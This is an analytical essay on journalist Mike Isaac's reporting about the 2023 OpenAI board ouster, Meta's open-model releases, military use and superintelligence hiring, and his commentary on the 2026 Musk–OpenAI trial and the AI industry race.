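OpenAI had an obvious interest in telling customers and regulators that the dispute had nothing to do with safety, and it published a summary rather than the underlying evidence. But people with different interests have since agreed with the finding. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Toner, who had every reason to say she was protecting humanity, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever's memo began with allegations of lying and office politics.

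A better argument for Isaac's reading is that at least one of the alleged lies was about safety review. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, the internal committee that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No" (Peters, *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the committee. Sutskever's memo also had a section on this incident, which involved GPT-4 Turbo, but he conceded that he had never known first-hand what Altman wanted.

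*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the ouster on DeepLearning.AI's website, lists a similar complaint, that Altman had not told the board about Microsoft testing GPT-4 in India without a committee's approval. Toner has also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Sutskever himself connected honesty and safety. He testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals, according to Reuters. During the weekend of negotiations, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". A director who thinks AI could be catastrophic will be much less willing to tolerate a chief executive who misleads the board about how the company tests it. Isaac was partly right, because safety was one reason the directors took the alleged deception so seriously.

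But there is little evidence that "accelerationism" explains the firing. No one has shown that the directors voted to slow down OpenAI's research or fired Altman for refusing to do so. Murati's 2022 memo did complain about speed, but she wanted clearer priorities. Isaac's mistake is understandable because he was speaking live, before much of the evidence was available. The December story is harder to excuse, since its own details pointed mostly to a fight over trust and control.

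### Zvi's criticism and the Times's lawsuit

Zvi attacked the December story's framing as soon as it came out. He disliked Cade Metz, one of its four authors, and told his readers to treat the story's claims accordingly, but he made some good points.

He wrote that the story gave the impression that only the independent directors worried about AI becoming more intelligent than people. But Altman had signed a public statement about the danger of extinction from AI, and building such systems safely was OpenAI's stated goal. If both sides believed in the danger, that belief alone can't explain why they fell out.

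Zvi also found the reporters inconsistent about how Altman fought back. They wrote that he had gone to war with the board within hours, then described friends and employees slowly talking him into it. Zvi believed the first version and thought Altman's allies had shaped the second. The trial has not settled which is right. Around 2.30 on the Monday morning, Altman asked Murati what would improve matters and wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He sounds reluctant to fight there, but he had also told her that he and Nadella needed to start preparing a "plan b".

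Zvi's other objection has held up poorly. He rejected the Times's conclusion that Altman had won and that wealthy technology interests were in charge, because he thought the new directors might restrain Altman. Three months later, the directors expressed "full confidence" in Altman and returned him to the board. He was still chief executive when he testified in May 2026, and investors by then valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Newsday.

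The Times's own interests are a separate reason for suspicion. In December 2023 the paper sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, accusing them of using its articles to build their AI systems without permission. The suit was under way when Isaac and his colleagues published the story about Murati in March 2024. They disclosed the suit in the story, as they should have, but disclosure does not remove the conflict. The first two stories came out before the suit, but the dispute may have already begun, since newspapers do not usually decide to sue quickly.

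The central claims of the March story have held up well, and that is where one would expect to see any distortion caused by the lawsuit. Murati's memo exists, Sutskever did complain to directors, and both said so under oath in a case that the Times had not brought. The reporters had also printed things that hurt Altman's opponents, especially Toner's remark about destroying the company. The suit could still have affected which stories the paper pursued or how prominently it ran them, and outsiders cannot check that. The sources are a bigger worry than the lawsuit, because those who spoke to the Times about the board's discussions had often taken part in the fight, and some of what they knew was second-hand.

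## What has Isaac reported about Meta, and how does he explain the AI race?

At OpenAI, Isaac and his colleagues reported on a fight over who ran the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was clearly in charge there, and the Times's stories about Meta cover what he did with his AI models and how much he would spend when they fell behind.

### Open models and the military

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model of the kind that powers chatbots. Meta gave the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to academics, government researchers and others who applied by email and passed its vetting. Producing such weights normally took hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, so few outsiders could have made their own. Within days someone had posted LLaMA's weights on 4chan, a message board known for spreading false claims.

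The NZ Herald ran the Times's story about the release without a byline, so it is safer to credit the Times than Isaac. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Times that progress is faster when technology is open, and asked whether people wanted every AI system "under the control of a couple of powerful American companies". Meta also had a commercial motive. If developers everywhere built on its tools, OpenAI and Google would find it harder to push the company aside. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, worried that open release could lead to misuse.

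The critics' best evidence came from Stanford, where researchers had built their own system on LLaMA and put it online. One of them, Moussa Doumbouya, got it to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write in support of Hitler's views. The Times saw screenshots of these responses and a private chat in which Doumbouya compared public release to "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford took the system down. LeCun argued in defence that people could already produce disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks could stop it from spreading. That is a fair answer about propaganda, but not about instructions for a crime, which one person can follow without publishing anything.

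In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its ban on using its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries". The exception covered US agencies, their contractors (including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril) and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* names no author, but Slashdot's *Meta Permits Its AI Models To Be Used For US Military Purposes* identifies it as the Times's report.

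Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented the exception as support for "democratic values" in a global race. Two people with knowledge of the company told the Times that one motive was executives' fear that governments would regulate open models harshly. That fear had grown the week before, when news broke that state-linked Chinese institutes had built software for the People's Liberation Army on top of Llama. Meta replied that China had no authorisation to do so. But a company has little control over how others use a model once it has published the weights, and the old ban had mostly held back those willing to obey it, such as American defence contractors.

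### Zuckerberg's pursuit of superintelligence

Isaac and Metz gave a much fuller account of what went wrong at Meta that spring in a June 2025 article, *In pursuit of Godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. They reported that Zuckerberg had publicly promised that Meta's next model would be a "beast" and had told employees he wanted it to rival OpenAI's. When Meta presented the model at its AI conference in April, it performed worse than competing models. Its voice features were not ready, and many of the developers who had come with high hopes left underwhelmed.

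Meta had claimed, citing its own tests, that its two new versions of Llama matched or beat comparable models from OpenAI and Google. Independent researchers quickly worked out that the company had designed those tests to make one of the models look better. Two people told the reporters that nobody had briefed Zuckerberg on the customised tests and that he was upset when he found out. This may be true, but it is also what people close to a chief executive would want printed. The failure itself is easier to confirm, as Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, also described the April model as a flop with possibly inflated scores.

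The reporters gave several reasons for Meta's trouble. Meta had less experience than its rivals with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and which others were using to build AI that "reasons". Its open releases had helped competitors such as the Chinese startup DeepSeek. Zuckerberg had tried to fix things by adding people, and the AI division grew from a few hundred to more than 1,000 in two years. Infighting followed, and some engineers burned out and left. Employees compared Zuckerberg's attention to the "Eye of Sauron", after the villain in *The Lord of the Rings*.

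After the April failure, Zuckerberg discussed what to do in a WhatsApp group with senior executives, including the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. In May he sidelined Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of generative AI, and began recruiting for a new lab to pursue superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. He chose Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang, 28, was the founder of Scale AI, a startup that supplies data for training models. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a minority stake, and Wang and several of his executives moved to Meta.

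Isaac and Metz noted that Wang was "not known for having deep technical expertise" but had many contacts in the field. Goldman explained that Meta did not buy the company outright because regulators find it harder to block a deal that combines an investment with hiring, and added that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all used similar arrangements.

The story's most quoted figures are about pay. In June alone, Meta reached out to more than 45 OpenAI researchers. Two people familiar with the matter said that at least one formal offer was as high as $100 million, and at least four of the researchers accepted jobs. The $100 million offer was evidently near the top of the range, so we can't infer much from it about what a typical recruit got. Goldman wrote that Meta had reportedly offered dozens of researchers between seven and nine figures, and that an investor had heard of three cases in which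 Meta still lost the candidate to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Bosworth partly confirmed this account, telling CNBC that the price of talent was "kind of unprecedented" in his 20 years as a technology executive and that Altman had made counteroffers. Zuckerberg also approached Sutskever, who by then had his own startup, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever turned him down, and Meta then negotiated with the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

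Two people also told Isaac and Metz that executives in the AI division had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and adopting closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead. A Meta spokesperson said the company was "fully committed to developing Llama" and planned several more releases that year. Both statements could be true, since the executives may have discussed the change without deciding to make it.

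Later events suggest that the reporters had noticed something important, though. Meta still releases some models openly, but so far it has kept its best ones closed. Its leading models are now called Muse. When it launched the most advanced of them, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, it would not say whether it would release any of that family openly, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). Wang insisted that Meta was "still committed to open source", and he had some grounds for saying so. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, 2026) described the open release in August of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer with one graphics card, and said more would follow.

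The hiring produced results. In June 2026 Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called the new lab's Muse Spark the company's "most credible AI model yet", and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an upgrade in July. But a week before the upgrade, news came out that Zuckerberg had told staff that Meta's work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, had not sped up as he expected. By then the company had laid off about 10% of its employees that year and moved more than 7,000 others to AI work. In April it had forecast capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026).

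Wang says the Wonder models are "true frontier models", and in Meta's published benchmarks they match or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried cautioned that independent tests had not yet confirmed this. Meta's handling of its benchmarks in April 2025 is a reason to wait for those tests.

Isaac and Metz portrayed Zuckerberg as willing to pay almost anything to avoid being left behind, and he has since said much the same about himself. In the interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the models, and asking Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?"

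### Weapons and valuations

Isaac has covered the whole industry since he became Silicon Valley correspondent in July 2025. That August, The Japan Times carried his story "Silicon Valley is in its 'hard tech' era", about young companies that make weapons. Startups had been making apps for paying by phone a decade earlier, and were now building drones armed with AI-guided cruise missiles.

The photograph with the story shows Bosworth at a military ceremony in June 2025. He and three other current or former technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer Kevin Weil, became lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new unit that advises the Army on technology for potential combat. Seven months earlier, Meta's rules still forbade military use of its models.

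On 28 May 2026, Isaac and Metz (2026) reported that OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had passed it as the most highly valued AI startup. Investors had put in $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money, up from $380 billion about three months earlier. Isaac and Metz put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. Newsday's figure for OpenAI that month was $852 billion, which probably includes the cash raised in its last round. Anthropic's valuation is higher than either figure.

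### What Isaac thinks drives the race

Isaac spent three weeks in the Oakland courtroom where Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial, but he kept his opinions out of his print coverage. In *OpenAI trial starts with two very different tales*, Metz and Isaac (2026) reported both Musk's charge that Altman had stolen a charity and the reply of OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who called it "sour grapes". They also reported, awkwardly for Musk, that he admitted to taking part in discussions about a for-profit arm and said he could accept one "as long as the tail did not wag the dog".

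In NHPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to defend company* (2026), a radio interview from 13 May, Isaac said the case came down to "which billionaire you believe". He used nearly the same words in The Daily's *The Courtroom Showdown Between Elon Musk and Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the Times's podcast released on 18 May. This described the lawyers' approach well, but the jury never had to choose between the two men, because it decided that afternoon that Musk had sued too late. Isaac had declined to predict a winner. Three days later, in Amanpour and Company's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) on PBS, he rejected Musk's complaint that he had lost on a technicality. Isaac said the time limit was "law", though he agreed that the jury had not reached the substance of Musk's other claims.

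Isaac's explanation of how the founders fell out starts with money. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI. Around 2017, Altman and Brockman began to think the work might cost billions, more than any nonprofit was likely to raise, so they turned to Microsoft. On PBS, Isaac stressed that this was the two founders' version of why they wanted a different structure. But he himself thought the scale of spending had changed how technology companies compete. His editor had told him she had never seen Silicon Valley so crazy, and he agreed. He said on Amanpour and Company that AI companies were now courting governments because venture capital investors could not provide enough money.

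Isaac thinks money also explains much of the personal nastiness. On The Daily he described companies collecting damaging information about each other to use in lawsuits, and doing whatever they could to stop people investing in competitors. Before the trial, Musk had warned Brockman that he and Altman would be the most hated men on earth. When the PBS interviewer brought this up, Isaac said that damaging Altman's reputation was probably the larger goal of the suit, and that Musk "did kind of win in that regard". Altman also has a personal rival in Anthropic's Amodei. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reported that at least one OpenAI employee left for Anthropic around the time of Altman's agreement with the Pentagon, and that Altman later admitted his hurried announcement of the agreement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

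Isaac called the attack on Altman's honesty "pretty devastating" in the NHPR interview. He was judging its effect in court and did not say whether he believes Altman. On The Daily, he said the board had fired Altman for not being candid with the company's executives, but its statement had accused Altman of not being candid with the board. The error is surprising because Isaac had co-written the main accounts of the ouster.

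Isaac is also interested in control, as he was in his book about Uber. He told PBS that Musk "likes to be in control of things" and that the founders split after Musk proposed moving OpenAI inside Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers said something similar in court, for their own reasons. But Isaac raised the broader question of who should be in charge of advanced AI if it works, and who has the right intentions. He wasn't sure the trial had answered it.

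On safety, Isaac mostly reports what other people believe. He told The Daily that he is usually cynical when people in Silicon Valley talk about saving humanity, but that the old emails had impressed him. He said Musk, Altman and Brockman had worried about AI in private, when hardly anyone else cared, and "weren't performing on an email chain of three people". The emails are weaker evidence of sincerity than he suggests, because Musk was paying for everything and was known to fear AI, which gave the other two good reason to sound frightened as well. They do show that the founders were talking this way years before it could help them sell anything.

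At the end of the podcast, Isaac said that "there are people who believe this is actually existential", and that for them the question is what happens to the human race if they fail. Speaking for himself, he added that there was no coming back from such high stakes, but he didn't say whether he meant the money or human survival. He doesn't say in any of the three interviews whether he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely that is, or whether companies should slow down, so it would be wrong to count him among either the people who fear AI or those who dismiss the danger.

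Isaac's own stated worry is about the economy. He told Amanpour and Company that AI companies were "propping up significant parts of the economy" and that ordinary people were exposed through index funds and retirement accounts. He asked what would happen to those savings if the technology turned out to be less revolutionary than its makers claim, or if people with poor judgement were running the companies. The first concern, that AI will disappoint, is nearly the opposite of the fear that led to OpenAI's founding.

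Isaac told PBS in November 2023 that the ouster was a battle between safety and accelerationism, but in 2026 he emphasized money, rivalry and control. He may not have changed his mind, since the first account was about the directors and the second was about two billionaires. Still, the second account fits the evidence about the ouster better than the first.
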